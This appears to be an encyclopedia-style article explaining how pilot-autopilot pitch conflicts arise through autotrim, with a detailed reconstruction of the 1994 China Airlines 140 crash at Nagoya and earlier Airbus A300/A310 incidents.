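# Pilot–autopilot authority conflicts in airliner accidents

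## How a pilot and an autopilot share an airliner's controls

An authority conflict arises when a pilot and an automatic system try to steer an airliner onto incompatible flight paths at the same time. The pilot may be pushing the nose down towards the runway while the autopilot, set to climb, drives it up. Their inputs can cancel out for a while, and the aircraft may fly smoothly in the meantime. The danger is mostly in pitch, the nose-up and nose-down motion, because two separate tail surfaces control it, and the pilot can end up controlling one while the autopilot controls the other. The best-known case ended in the crash of China Airlines flight 140 at Nagoya, Japan, in 1994.

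### What raises and lowers the nose

An aircraft pitches about its centre of gravity. In ordinary level flight the tail pushes gently downwards. The nose rises if the tail pushes down harder and drops if it pushes less. According to *Flight Controls*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's handbook for pilots, the strength of this turning effect, called the pitching moment, depends on how far the tail is from the centre of gravity and how aerodynamically effective it is.

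The stabiliser is the large horizontal tail surface. On an airliner, the whole surface tilts slowly to set the long-term balance. The elevator is a smaller, faster-acting surface hinged behind it. The pilot moves the elevator with the control column, forward for nose-down and back for nose-up. If the stabiliser's angle suits the current speed and thrust, the elevator can rest near neutral and nobody has to hold the column. If the angle is far off, the aircraft has a mistrim, and either the pilot or the autopilot must keep the elevator deflected to compensate.

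Moving the stabiliser by one degree has considerably more effect than moving the elevators by one degree, because it moves a larger surface. On the Airbus A300-600R, the stabiliser and elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) on the Nagoya crash by Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission.

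Thrust also affects pitch. When an engine's line of thrust passes above or below the centre of gravity, changing the throttle changes the pitching moment, according to Kitplanes' *Design Process*, a guide for aircraft builders. Most airliners carry their engines below the wing, under the centre of gravity, so adding power tends to raise the nose.

For small departures from steady flight, the pitch balance is a sum of three moments:

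M = a·S + b·E + c·T

S is the stabiliser's angle and E the elevator's, both in degrees nose-up from the in-trim position. T is the thrust above what steady flight needs. The factors a, b and c give the effectiveness of each. The aircraft is in balance when M is zero, and its nose rises when M is positive. The wing and fuselage also produce moments, but these change little while the aircraft stays close to its starting condition. On a large airliner, a is bigger than b. Both shrink as the aircraft slows, and at half the airspeed the same tail deflection gives about a quarter of the moment. Thrust keeps most of its effect, so when a slow aircraft is at full power, the engines push the nose up strongly and the elevator is weak at holding it down.

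A rising nose is dangerous because it can increase the angle of attack, which the FAA defines as the acute angle between the wing's chord line (leading edge to trailing edge) and the direction of the oncoming air. A larger angle gives more lift up to a point, after which the airflow separates from the wing and the wing stalls. As an aircraft slows, it needs a larger angle to stay up.

### What the automation does

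An autopilot moves the control surfaces. On an airliner with a conventional control column, its servo motors move the same linkage as the pilot's column, so a pilot who pushes hard enough can overpower the servo and move the elevator. A flight director only shows steering cues on the pilot's display. An autothrottle, or autothrust, sets engine power.

Each of these works in modes. A mode is a set of behaviours with a target, such as holding an altitude or following a radio beam down to the runway. Go-around mode abandons a landing and climbs away. *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2016), the FAA's guidance for aircraft manufacturers, says this mode should first rotate the aircraft to stop the descent and then hold a safe climbing speed, while the autothrottle adds thrust. Go-around mode therefore raises T in the sum above and commands nose-up elevator at the same time.

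The mode annunciator is the display strip that shows the crew which modes are active and which are armed, meaning ready to take over once some condition is met. American rules do not accept the position of a selector switch as a substitute. The difference matters partly because automation sometimes changes mode without any request from the crew. It also matters because, under the same FAA guidance, an autopilot should engage in a mode that matches the flight director's current mode, so a pilot who switches the autopilot on can inherit a target that somebody selected earlier, perhaps by accident.

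### Why the stabiliser keeps moving

An autopilot steers with the elevator first. *Autopilot malfunction* (2002), by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigator, describes the sequence on the A300-600. The autopilot deflects the elevator to correct the altitude, and after a short delay the trim system adjusts the stabiliser. As the stabiliser takes over the load, the elevator drifts back towards neutral and the movement stops. This process, called autotrim, is unobtrusive in normal flight and leaves the aircraft in balance for a pilot who takes over.

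Mathematically, autotrim behaves as an integrator, a device that adds up an error over time. Let u be the nose-up correction that the autopilot is still commanding. Then, in the simplest model,

dS/dt = k·u, so that S(t) = S(0) + k∫u dt

where k sets the speed of the trim. Many real trim motors run at a fixed rate once the load passes some threshold, which alters the timing and little else. The stabiliser stops when u reaches zero or when it runs out of travel. In undisturbed flight u soon reaches zero, because the aircraft responds and the error disappears. A pilot who holds the elevator the other way prevents that.

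In this example, an airliner is in level flight at 5,000 feet, in trim, with the autopilot holding that altitude. The pilot wants to descend and pushes the column forward without switching the autopilot off. We assume that one degree of stabiliser has the same effect as two degrees of elevator (a = 2, b = 1), that thrust stays constant, and that this autopilot neither disconnects under force on the column nor stops trimming.

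The pilot applies two degrees of nose-down elevator, so M = −2 and the aircraft starts to descend. The autopilot now commands nose-up, but its servo cannot overpower the pilot to move the elevator. The command therefore persists, and autotrim moves the stabiliser nose-up. After one degree of stabiliser travel, M = 2×1 − 2 = 0. The descent gradually stops and the aircraft levels off at, say, 4,900 feet, which is still above the altitude the pilot wants. Because the aircraft is also below the autopilot's target, autotrim keeps moving the stabiliser. The pilot feels the nose rising and pushes harder. By the time the stabiliser has moved three degrees, the pilot is holding six degrees of nose-down elevator to stay level, and the altitude has barely changed.

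The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission found this kind of cancellation in the Nagoya flight data, where nose-down elevator offset the nose-up stabiliser and the aircraft flew level for a time. The balance cannot last, because the elevator may reach the end of its travel while the stabiliser still has some left, and then the nose rises however hard the pilot pushes. If the pilot relaxes instead, the elevator returns to neutral, and in the example M jumps from zero to +6. Adding power to escape strengthens the nose-up tendency at first, because thrust adds another nose-up term to the sum.

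In *Autopilot overriding protection* (1996), the French civil aviation authority (DGAC) told A300 and A310 operators that prolonged override of the autopilot in pitch puts the aircraft out of trim, which could make it hard to control if the crew then disengages the autopilot. The DGAC therefore gave the instruction to disengage the autopilot and also check the trim setting.

### Disengaging, changing mode, overriding

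A pilot disengages the autopilot by pressing a button on the control wheel. American rules require a button on each pilot's wheel, and both visual and audible warnings once the autopilot has disengaged. From then on the pilot alone commands the elevator, but the stabiliser stays where autotrim left it. If that position is wrong, the aircraft may lurch when the autopilot disengages, which engineers call a transient.

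When a pilot changes the autopilot's mode, the autopilot keeps flying but with a different target. Changing the mode can take more than one button. On the A300-600R, according to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, a crew could leave go-around mode only by selecting both a lateral and a longitudinal mode other than land mode; pressing the land button alone did not exit the mode. The English translation of the commission's report uses "disengage" both for leaving a mode and for switching off the autopilot. Pilots can use the word in both senses too, so an instruction to "disengage it" can be ambiguous.

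Overriding means pushing or pulling on the controls while the autopilot remains engaged, which is close to the FAA's definition. According to FAA guidance, a pilot may shove the controls hard to avoid another aircraft, apply a small, slow, sustained force to "assist" the autopilot in a manoeuvre, or lean on the column without meaning to. Slow, sustained force gives an integrator in the autopilot the most time to accumulate error, even though it looks harmless.

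What happens next depends on the design. An overridden autopilot can do any of the following:

- It can disengage, once the force on the column passes a threshold. This is a force disconnect.
- It can yield for a while. In what the FAA calls a "supervisory override", the pilot overpowers the servo and positions the aircraft, and on release the autopilot resumes control in the same mode.
- It can hold, keeping its servo working against the pilot while the stabiliser stays still.
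- It can trim the other way, as in the level-flight example.

One aircraft type can respond in several of these ways when a pilot pushes or pulls against the autopilot. The FAA's *Recurrent Training on the Hazard of Attempting to Counter Autopilot Commands* (1995), a bulletin on the A300 and A310, reported that above 1,500 feet a force of about 33 pounds on an A300's column disconnected the autopilot. Below that height, in land or go-around mode, no force on the column would disconnect it, and the stabiliser might move opposite to the pilot's input. While the autopilot was capturing the radio beams that lead to the runway, supervisory override applied instead. A pilot who had learned at cruising height to disconnect the autopilot with a firm push could therefore find that this didn't work near the ground.

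The pitch trim switches on the control wheel normally let a pilot move the stabiliser. In most modes, using them disengaged the autopilot, but in land or go-around mode, according to the same bulletin, they neither disengaged it nor moved the stabiliser.

### What counts as an authority conflict

In *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, Tessier and Dehais (2012) formally define authority. An agent has authority over a resource, relative to another agent, if it can control that resource to the other's detriment. They grade this authority. An agent with "access" can use the resource. An agent with "pre-emptability" can take it from the other agent whenever it needs to. If an agent has a "control guarantee", the other agent cannot take the resource back. If both agents have pre-emptability, they can keep taking the resource from each other indefinitely, which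 Tessier and Dehais consider inefficient or even dangerous.

Their scheme fits the A300's tail rather well if we treat the elevator and the stabiliser as separate resources. In go-around mode at low height, the pilot could pre-empt the elevator by pushing hard enough on the control column. The autopilot had something close to a control guarantee over the stabiliser while it stayed engaged, so neither fully controlled the aircraft's pitch.

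Tessier and Dehais define a conflict as a situation in which one agent's goal prevents another from achieving its own. Their examples of crew–automation conflict even include an autopilot that has disconnected without the crew noticing, although nothing is opposing the pilots in that case. In the narrower sense, an authority conflict requires both parties to be acting on the flight path at once, towards goals that cannot both be met. An override is therefore not always a conflict, because a pilot who helps the autopilot to settle on a radio beam is working towards the same goal. The automation may also override the pilot, if the pilot's input would carry the aircraft outside its permitted limits.

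A component failure can cause the same mistrim even when the pilots are not opposing the autopilot. The BFU investigated an A300-600 that took off from Munich in December 2002 with a displaced contact in a connector and a software error that stopped the trim computer from detecting it. During the climb, the stabiliser crept nose-down while the autopilot held the elevator the other way. When the crew disengaged the autopilot, the column jumped forward and the aircraft lost 1,000 feet before climbing again. A failure can also stop the trim from moving. GSAC's *Loss of auto-trim function* (2000), a French airworthiness directive, traces a potential mistrim to a single open wire between two computers. Remedies aimed at pilots overriding the autopilot would not have prevented either problem.

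In mode confusion, the pilots misunderstand what the aircraft is about to do. For example, they may believe that the autopilot will level off when its active mode will carry on climbing. If nobody touches the controls, there are no opposing inputs and so no authority conflict. Mode confusion can easily lead to one, though, because a pilot surprised by the aircraft's behaviour may well use the controls to oppose it before working out which mode is active.

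Two pilots can also make opposite inputs, and Tessier and Dehais list pilot–co-pilot conflict alongside pilot–system conflict. Crews have a spoken procedure for this, in which one pilot announces that they are taking control and the other releases the controls. An autopilot disengages only through the buttons, force thresholds and internal logic built into it.

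## China Airlines 140 at Nagoya, second by second

China Airlines flight 140 left Taipei for Nagoya on the evening of 26 April 1994 with 256 passengers and 15 crew aboard. The weather was good, and the crew could see the runway. Late in the approach, the first officer accidentally triggered the go-around lever. The aircraft hit the ground one hundred seconds later, and 264 people died. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission found no malfunction that contributed to the crash.

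The times below are in UTC, nine hours behind Japan time, so the crash at about 11:15:45 happened just after 8:15 p.m. local time.

The first officer, who was flying, was 26 and had 1,624 flight hours, about 1,034 of them on the A300-600R, according to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Nagoya A300 Accident Report* (1996), a web edition of the same findings. The captain was 42 and had 8,340 hours, 1,350 of them on the type. He had come to the airline from the Taiwanese air force and had flown two versions of the Boeing 747 as a first officer, experience that may have mattered later. Before and during the descent, he coached the first officer at length, then told him to fly at his own discretion.

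### A touch on the go lever

At 11:11:35 the first officer, with the captain's consent, disengaged both autopilots to fly the rest of the approach by hand, but left the autothrottle on. By 11:13:27 the crew had lowered the landing gear, set the landing flaps and finished the checklist. The aircraft was following the glide path, the usual three-degree descent path, at about 140 knots. It was in trim, with the stabiliser at −5.3° (negative is nose-up) and the elevator within a degree of neutral.

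The A300-600R's go levers, which select go-around mode, sit just below the thrust lever knobs. A pilot pulls a go lever in the same direction the thrust levers move to reduce power, which is also the direction the fingers close when gripping the knob. At 11:14:05, at about 1,070 feet, the first officer triggered one. The commission could not establish why. He may have mistaken it for the nearby autothrottle disconnect button or triggered it while adjusting the thrust.

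The flight director switched to go-around mode and the autothrottle began to add power. The first officer stopped the increase in power within about three seconds, eased the thrust levers back slightly and pushed the column forward. Neither input was large enough, and the aircraft levelled off at about 1,040 feet as the glide path descended below it. The captain noticed almost at once what had happened, and at 11:14:10 he told the first officer that he had triggered the go lever. The first officer agreed that he had "touched a little". Two seconds later the captain said "disengage it".

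Up to this point there was no authority conflict, because no autopilot was engaged and a pilot with the runway in sight can ignore a flight director's cues. The crew could have reduced thrust, pushed the nose down and landed by hand with the wrong mode still on the display.

### Thirty-one seconds with the autopilots on

At 11:14:18 one of the pilots engaged both autopilots, and neither pilot announced it. The flight director was in go-around mode, so the autopilots engaged in that mode too. The first officer was already holding 3.5° of nose-down elevator. The autopilots could not move the elevator against his push, so autotrim began to move the stabiliser nose-up.

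The pilot was pushing hard. According to the crew manual, overpowering the autopilot's control of the elevator in go-around mode took a push of about 20 kilograms, more than the roughly 15 kilograms that would have disconnected the autopilot in cruise.

He also seems to have tried to trim the load away. At 11:14:20, 11:14:34 and 11:14:39, the cockpit voice recorder picked up a sound that the commission took to be the trim switch on the control wheel. The switch had no effect while an autopilot was engaged.

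At 11:14:24 the first officer began to reduce thrust, which weakened the nose-up tendency, and at about 11:14:26 the aircraft started down again. Its pitch, the angle of the nose above the horizon, fell to 1.2°. A crew trying to get back to the glide path would have thought that pushing the control column was working. But the stabiliser was still moving, and by 11:14:30 its nose-up effect exceeded the elevator's nose-down effect and the nose was rising again. At 11:14:37 the stabiliser reached −12.3°, which the commission treats as full nose-up.

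The figures in the table come from the commission's flight-recorder chart (MIT OpenCourseWare hosts a clear copy). Heights are pressure altitudes. Near the lowest point of the approach, these were about 140 feet greater than the height above the ground.

| Time | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | Stabiliser | Elevator | Pitch | Crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:14:05 | 1,070 | 141 | −5.3° | 0.3° down | 4.0° | First officer triggers the go lever |
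| 11:14:18 | 1,040 | 145 | −5.3° | 3.5° down | 5.3° | Autopilots engaged; no announcement |
| 11:14:25 | about 1,040 | 146 | −6.7° | 5.6° down | 4.6° | Captain, two seconds earlier: "Push down, push it down" |
| 11:14:31 | descending | 141 | −9.5° | 6.0° down | 1.8° | Captain, one second earlier: "you are using the GO AROUND mode" |
| 11:14:37 | 880 | 138 | −12.3° | 8.5° down | 3.5° | First officer tries the trim switch just before and just after |
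| 11:14:49 | 700 | 129 | −12.3° | 9.9° down | 5.5° | First officer: "Sir, auto pilot disengaged" |
| 11:14:57 | 570 | 127 | −12.3° | 9.9° down | 8.6° | Captain, one second later: "I, that land mode?" |
| 11:15:03 | 500 | 128 | −12.3° | 14.1° down | 10.6° | Captain takes over |
| 11:15:11 | 600 | 135 | −12.3° | 14.1° down | 21.5° | Captain: "GO lever" |
| 11:15:18 | climbing | 124 | −11.3° | 14.1° down | 36.2° | Crew retracting the flaps |
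| 11:15:25 | climbing | 87 | −8.1° | 11.7° down | 52.2° | Captain, four seconds earlier: "if this goes on, it will stall" |
| 11:15:31 | 1,730 | no valid reading | −7.4° | 11.3° down | 43.8° | First officer begins shouting for power at about this time |
| 11:15:40 | falling | 102 | −7.0° | 10.2° up | −12.0° | Captain pulling back |

The autopilots would presumably have flown an ordinary go-around if nobody had touched the column after 11:14:18. The first officer could also have made an ordinary, though untidy, landing if nobody had engaged the autopilots.

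### How much elevator was left

The pitch sum from the previous section, M = a·S + b·E + c·T, gives a rough idea of how close the crew came to running out of control. The stabiliser moved from −5.3° to −12.3°, so S = 7. The commission gave no ratio between the effects of the two surfaces, so assume, as before, that one degree of stabiliser is worth two degrees of elevator (a = 2, b = 1). With thrust at its steady value, balance requires

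2 × 7 + E = 0, so E = −14

That is 14° of nose-down elevator, and the limit is 15°. On this assumption, holding the original attitude would have left only 1° of nose-down travel for any other maneuver.

At 11:14:49 the first officer was holding 9.9° of nose-down elevator, about 9.6° more than at the start. That gives M = 14 − 9.6 = +4.4, an unbalanced nose-up moment equal to that of 4.4° of elevator. The nose rose slowly because an aircraft resists being tipped away from the airspeed and angle of attack at which it balances. Moving the stabiliser had changed that balance point, so the aircraft was settling towards a slower speed and a higher angle of attack. The recorded angle of attack rose from 4.6° at 11:14:25 to 12.2° at 11:14:57.

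The two-to-one ratio is an assumption, and the recorder data suggest it may be somewhat high. In the seven seconds after the autopilots engaged, the stabiliser moved 1.4° and the first officer added 2.1° of elevator, while the aircraft stayed nearly level. That suggests a ratio of about 1.5, although the pitch was decreasing slightly and he had just begun to reduce thrust. At 1.5, balance would need 10.5° of elevator, and at 2.5 it would need 17.5°, more than the aircraft had. Even 10.5° is more than two-thirds of the elevator's travel, before counting any effect from the engines.

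### Why disengaging the autopilots was not enough

At 11:14:49 the first officer disengaged both autopilots. This ended the authority conflict in the strict sense, since only the pilots were now moving the controls. But the stabiliser stayed at −12.3°, where autotrim had left it.

The column did become easier to push. The elevator moved further down, and both pitch and angle of attack fell briefly. A few seconds later the first officer eased off slightly, probably to adjust the pitch, and both rose again. The commission did not think easing off made much difference, because given the trends in speed and pitch, the angle of attack would eventually have reached a dangerous level anyway. Two seconds after disengaging the autopilots, the first officer told the captain, "Sir, I still cannot push it down."

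The aircraft needed nose-down trim, and the trim switch worked again once the autopilots were off, but the stabiliser did not move for the next 22 seconds. Perhaps the first officer had pressed the switch three times without effect and no longer thought of it as a solution, but the recordings cannot confirm this. Autotrim had moved the stabiliser 7° in about 18 seconds. If the pilots' switch moved it at a similar speed, holding the switch for the eight seconds before the next event would have removed about three degrees of nose-up trim. At the assumed ratio, that is equivalent to six degrees of elevator, more than the whole imbalance at 11:14:49.

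Pressing the disconnect button earlier would have left much less to undo. At 11:14:25 the stabiliser had moved only 1.4° from its original position.

### Full power on a mistrimmed aircraft

At 11:14:57 the angle of attack passed 11.5° and triggered a protection called alpha floor. Alpha is the engineers' symbol for angle of attack. When it exceeds a threshold that depends on the flap setting, alpha floor commands maximum thrust, whatever the pilots have set. This is meant to prevent a stall by accelerating a slow aircraft.

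The engine pressure ratio, which indicates thrust on these engines, rose from 1.04 to more than 1.5 in about six seconds. The extra thrust pushed the nose up when the elevator had little authority left to counter it. The aircraft had also slowed, and at 127 knots each degree of elevator produced only about four-fifths of the moment it had produced at 141 knots. At 11:15:02 the first officer reported "throttle latched again", meaning that the display showed alpha floor's thrust command. A second later the captain took over.

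He pushed the column to its forward limit. The recorder logged 14.1° of elevator, which is full travel within the recorder's margin of error. He also pulled the thrust levers back, apparently because he still meant to land. The nose kept rising. At 11:15:08 he asked, "What's the matter with this?"

Alpha floor had the intended immediate effect. Speed rose by about ten knots, and the angle of attack fell from 12.2° to 8.7° by 11:15:11. But the aircraft was now climbing steeply, and its pitch rose from 8.6° to 21.5° over the same 14 seconds. In a climb the air meets the aircraft from ahead and above, so the angle of attack can fall while the pitch rises. Alpha floor had delayed the stall by starting a climb that the aircraft could not sustain. The commission called alpha floor "incompatible" with the mistrim and concluded that the surge of thrust had left the crew with fewer ways to recover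 and less time to do so.

At 11:15:11 the captain gave up on the landing, called "GO lever" and pushed the thrust levers forward again. He had chosen the climb that the autopilots had been set to fly since 11:14:18. But the stabiliser was far from a suitable position for a normal go-around, and the extra thrust increased the nose-up moment again.

A pilot in that position has three ways to lower the nose: push the column forward, retrim the stabiliser or reduce power. The captain was already pushing the column as far as it would go. He used the trim switch only in short bursts, which moved the stabiliser from −12.3° to −10.9° in about eight seconds. The commission took this as a sign that he did not know how far out of trim the aircraft was. Reducing power would have helped lower the nose, but the speed was falling, and pilots instinctively add power when an aircraft is slow. At 11:15:20,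 with the nose 40° up and the speed down to 115 knots, he pulled the thrust levers back. One went almost to idle, but the other moved only slightly. The commission thought his hand had probably slipped off the levers while he was pushing the column. By 11:15:27 one of the pilots had returned both levers nearly to full thrust.

The crew also retracted the flaps past the normal initial setting for a go-around, which added to the nose-up moment. From about 11:15:21, another protection, alpha trim, probably began moving the stabiliser nose-down. Alpha trim works only with the autopilots off, so it had not been available during the crew's conflict with them. It brought the stabiliser back to −7.4° by 11:15:27 and then stopped, probably because the trim system had tripped off.

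The aircraft stalled at about 11:15:25, with its nose more than 52° above the horizon. The stall warning sounded for two seconds, then stopped because the airspeed had dropped below 75 knots, where the computer no longer treated its angle-of-attack reading as valid. The aircraft coasted up to about 1,730 feet, then fell, rolling from side to side. The warning resumed at 11:15:40 and continued until impact.

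The aircraft was almost level when it hit the ground beside the runway, but it was descending at an angle of about 32°. All seven survivors had been sitting ahead of the wings.

### Why pressing LAND did not leave go-around mode

The captain knew which mode the aircraft was in. He mentioned it at 11:14:10, 11:14:30 and 11:14:45, and the first officer acknowledged him. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission concluded that the crew tried to change to land mode but failed because they did not understand what the change required.

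Pressing the LAND button had no effect because a pilot first had to replace both the longitudinal part of go-around mode, which controls pitch, and the lateral part, which keeps the wings level. A pilot could do this by selecting vertical speed and heading modes, for example. After that, LAND would resume the landing, but only above a height of 400 feet.

The display made this harder to learn. If a pilot selected vertical speed first, the mode annunciator replaced "GO AROUND" with "V/S" and "HDG" (heading), and the pilot would naturally conclude that go-around mode was off. The commission found that the mode did not fully disengage until the pilot also selected a new lateral mode, and that the crew manual did not mention this. If the pilot selected the lateral mode first, "GO AROUND" also disappeared, but the longitudinal part of the mode stayed active and the autopilot would keep commanding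 a climb.

This did not mislead the crew at Nagoya about the current mode, because the annunciator correctly continued to show "GO AROUND". But it helps explain why two qualified pilots could look at that display, want to change the mode and not know how. The commission called leaving go-around mode and re-entering land mode just before touchdown "unusual in the final phase of approach", and crews would seldom have had reason to practise it.

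The evidence that the mode never changed is indirect but strong. Leaving go-around mode with both autopilots engaged would have disconnected the second one, and the recorder shows no disconnection. The stabiliser also kept moving against the first officer's push. The captain's puzzled "I, that land mode?" at 11:14:58 suggests he believed, or at least hoped, that the change had gone through.

The crew could have ended the conflict more easily by pressing the disconnect button on the control wheel and flying by hand. After the crash, Airbus recommended this to operators but warned that the aircraft might then be badly out of trim. The first officer pressed the button twelve seconds after the stabiliser had reached full nose-up.

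### What "disengage it" may have meant

The commission thought the captain most likely meant go-around mode when he said "disengage it" at 11:14:12. He would have seen "GO AROUND" on the display. The commission also considered the autothrottle, which had just added unwanted power, but the thrust record suggested that the first officer had already disconnected it by then. The captain cannot have meant the autopilots, because both were off.

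An earlier translation leaves a little more room for doubt. Almost two years before the final report, the NTSB (1994), the American accident investigator, quoted the captain as saying "retard a little and disengage". Pilots use "retard" to mean pulling back the thrust levers, so this version fits the autothrottle better.

The captain then used "disengage" to mean other things. At 11:14:26 he said "disengage that throttle", which the commission took as an instruction to pull the thrust back by hand. At 11:14:30, having pointed out the go-around mode, he told the first officer to "disengage again slowly, with your hand on". He may have meant a hand on the thrust lever, or on the button that changes the mode. After the captain took over, the first officer called "Disengage, disengage", probably about the autothrottle.

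Within a minute, the same word had referred to a mode, a lever and an automatic thrust system. In the recorded instructions, the captain never clearly told the first officer to switch off the autopilots. The first officer did not ask what the captain meant or report that he had been unable to change the mode. The captain did not check the display after each instruction to see whether anything had changed.

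### Why the captain kept ordering a push

The captain told the first officer several times to push, although pushing against an engaged autopilot in go-around mode was exactly what the crew manual warned against. The commission offered three possible reasons:

- He did not realise that the autopilots were engaged.
- He knew that they were engaged, but believed that the first officer had already left go-around mode.
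- He knew that they were engaged and thought that a pilot could safely overpower them, because of his experience on the Boeing 747-200 and 747-400.

The A300's design supports the third explanation. Its supervisory override function let a pilot help the autopilot capture a radio beam, with the control surface moving in proportion to the pilot's force. A pilot could do this on an ordinary approach without trouble. The commission suspected that such experience had led the crew to think they could override the autopilots during any phase of an approach.

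In go-around mode a push felt much the same and still moved the elevator, but autotrim worked against it. A pilot could not have told from the column which kind of override was taking place. The manual described the ability to overpower the autopilot as protection against a malfunction and cautioned pilots against using it in normal operation, but it gave no criterion for telling these situations apart. A pilot who suspected a malfunction, as the first officer may well have, could read the manual as permission to overpower the autopilot.

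The second explanation fits the captain's words least well late in the sequence. At 11:14:45 he was still pointing out that the aircraft was in go-around mode, so by then he can hardly have believed that the first officer had exited that mode. The explanation could still account for his order to push at 11:14:23, which came only eleven seconds after "disengage it".

The pilots also had different information. The first officer could feel the force on the column but said nothing about it until 11:14:51. The captain was reading the mode from the display and watching the runway, and may not have felt the force directly until he took over. The commission thought the first officer had held back under stress. He had made the original mistake, he was receiving one instruction after another, and he had lost the initiative that the captain had given him earlier. China Airlines required captains to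 keep their hands and feet in position on the controls while a first officer flew an approach. The commission could not determine whether this captain had done so. If he had, he should have felt at least some of the resistance.

### What the recordings could not settle

The recorder shows that both autopilots came on almost together at 11:14:18, but not who engaged them, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. Two seconds earlier the captain said one word, "That", which might have been an order to engage them, a repetition of "disengage it" or no instruction at all. The commission left three possibilities open: the first officer engaged them on the captain's order, the first officer did so without telling the captain, or the captain did so himself. Whoever engaged them probably meant to select land mode and let the autopilots bring the aircraft back to the glide path.

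The first officer's repeated use of the trim switch is weak evidence that the captain engaged the autopilots. If the first officer knew that the switch did not work with an autopilot engaged, his use of it suggests that he did not know the autopilots were on, and therefore had not engaged them himself. But he may have pressed the switch without thinking while pushing on the column.

It is also unclear whether he disengaged the autopilots at 11:14:49 on his own initiative, because a radio transmission masks the cockpit conversation just before then.

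The first officer's 1992 simulator check sheet included a demonstration of autopilot misuse in go-around mode, marked as complete, but the commission could not find out what the exercise involved. The captain had trained on a different simulator, using an older sheet that did not list this demonstration. French and Taiwanese officials told the commission that the captain's simulator did not reproduce the A300-600R's behaviour when a pilot overrides the autopilot in go-around mode. If that is right, he could have practised pushing against the autopilot there without seeing how the real aircraft would respond. The commission could not determine whether this had any bearing on the accident.

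Laboratory tests found ethanol in both pilots' remains. The bodies had lain unrefrigerated for 18 to 22 hours, and decomposition can produce ethanol at the concentrations found. The commission could not determine whether the pilots had drunk alcohol, and it did not list alcohol among the causes.

### The twelve causes

The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed twelve factors, which it said had caused the accident "as a chain or a combination":

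1. The first officer triggered the go lever by accident, and the design of the lever contributed.
2. The crew engaged the autopilots in go-around mode and continued the approach.
3. The first officer kept pushing on the captain's instructions, despite strong resistance.
4. The stabiliser moved against the elevators and put the aircraft badly out of trim.
5. No warning directly alerted the crew to the mistrim; the sound that accompanied manual trimming did not operate with the autopilots engaged.
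6. Neither pilot sufficiently understood the mode change or the override function, and unclear passages in Airbus's manual contributed to this.
7. The captain misjudged the situation during the approach, took over late and did not take appropriate action.
8. Alpha floor produced a large nose-up moment and narrowed the options for recovery.
9. After the captain took over, neither pilot was adequately aware of the state of the flight.
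10. The pilots coordinated poorly.
11. China Airlines had not yet fitted a modification that would have made the autopilots disconnect under force in go-around mode.
12. Airbus had not classed that modification as mandatory, and the French authority had not promptly ordered it.

The list does not rank the factors. FlightGlobal's *Japan blames Airbus and China Airlines for 1994 Nagoya airport* reported the outcome as blame for both companies, which is a fair reading because the entries cover the crew's actions, the aircraft's design and the handling of the modification. The factors differ in how much they explain. Better coordination might have prompted someone to disengage the autopilots sooner, but the modification would have worked whether or not either pilot understood the situation. The commission considered that it would have prevented the mistrim entirely, because the first officer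 was pushing harder than its 15-kilogram threshold.

The commission told the French authority that there was a limit to how thoroughly routine training could prepare a crew to handle rarely used functions in an emergency. It asked for a review of the automation, taking into account how people think and behave under stress.

In December 2003 the Nagoya District Court ordered China Airlines to pay about five billion yen to bereaved relatives and survivors, and cleared Airbus of liability.

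## Other flights in which crews flew against the autopilot

Nagoya was at least the fourth time that a crew had pushed against the autopilot on an Airbus A300 or A310 while autotrim moved the stabiliser the other way. The crews in 1985, 1989 and 1991 all recovered. Airbus's first fix did not cover go-around mode, in which the next two incidents occurred. A second fix added that mode, but China Airlines had not yet installed it on the aircraft that crashed. Similar conflicts later occurred on Fokker and Saab aircraft.

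### Three incidents before Nagoya

The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission collected accounts of the three incidents from Airbus and from the Finnish and German investigators.

On 1 March 1985 an A300-600 was descending on approach with the autopilot engaged. At 4,200 feet, the selected altitude, the autopilot began to hold level flight. The crew kept pushing the nose down, evidently because they thought the autopilot was off, and autotrim moved the stabiliser nose-up to bring the aircraft back to 4,200 feet. This was very similar to the level-flight example in the first section, except that the stabiliser reached its nose-up limit, the elevator reached its nose-down stop, and the nose settled about 10° above the horizon.

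The crew reduced thrust, probably to lower the nose, and the speed fell to 119 knots. When the power increased again, the nose rose to 24°. Then the autopilot changed mode, and in the new mode autotrim moved the stabiliser nose-down. The pitch decreased and the speed recovered. A few seconds later the captain took over and used the pitch trim, which disengaged the autopilot. By then the autopilot had begun to remove the mistrim.

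The incident at Helsinki on 9 January 1989 began much as the Nagoya accident did. At 860 feet, the captain of an A300B4, an older model, accidentally triggered the go levers. The autopilot was already engaged, so the conflict started as soon as he resisted the climb. He disconnected the autothrottle, pulled back the power and kept pushing the column, because he thought an automatic pull-up might be unpleasant for the passengers. The stabiliser had moved to 8° nose-up by the time the autopilot disengaged, either because the captain disengaged it or for an unknown reason.

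For several seconds the aircraft flew level at about 750 feet while the captain pushed on the column. Both pilots still believed that the autopilot was engaged. The captain then abandoned the approach and reactivated the autothrottle's go-around mode. Although he pushed the column fully forward, the nose rose to 35.5° and the speed dropped to 94 knots. He trimmed by hand instead of using the electric trim, and told the first officer to continue. The recovery began at 2,250 feet, and the aircraft was flying normally again at 1,540 feet. The sustained trimming probably explains why this crew recovered and the crew at Nagoya, whose captain trimmed only in short bursts, did not.

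The third crew, flying an A310 for the East German airline Interflug, selected go-around mode on purpose. On 11 February 1991 a controller told them to abandon their approach to Moscow, and they selected the mode at 1,275 feet with the autopilot engaged. The aircraft was light and climbed quickly, so the pilot pushed the column to reduce the pitch. The pilot only wanted a shallower climb than the autopilot was commanding, but autotrim still opposed the push. The elevator went to 14° nose-down and the stabiliser to 12° nose-up.

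At 1,503 feet the autopilot changed from go-around mode to capturing its selected altitude. The pilot was still pushing, which now disengaged the autopilot. The stabiliser stayed where it was, and the engines stayed at high thrust. The nose rose to 88°, and the speed fell to 30 knots.

The aircraft stalled at 4,327 feet, fell to 1,487 feet and climbed steeply again. It repeated this cycle, climbing higher each time, and reached 11,755 feet on the fourth climb. The crew still believed the autopilot was engaged. They recovered during the fourth descent, at 8,715 feet, after reducing thrust and inadvertently activating the electric trim.

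The Moscow aircraft lost 2,840 feet in its first fall. The Nagoya aircraft never climbed above about 1,730 feet, so its crew did not have enough height to recover from even one such fall.

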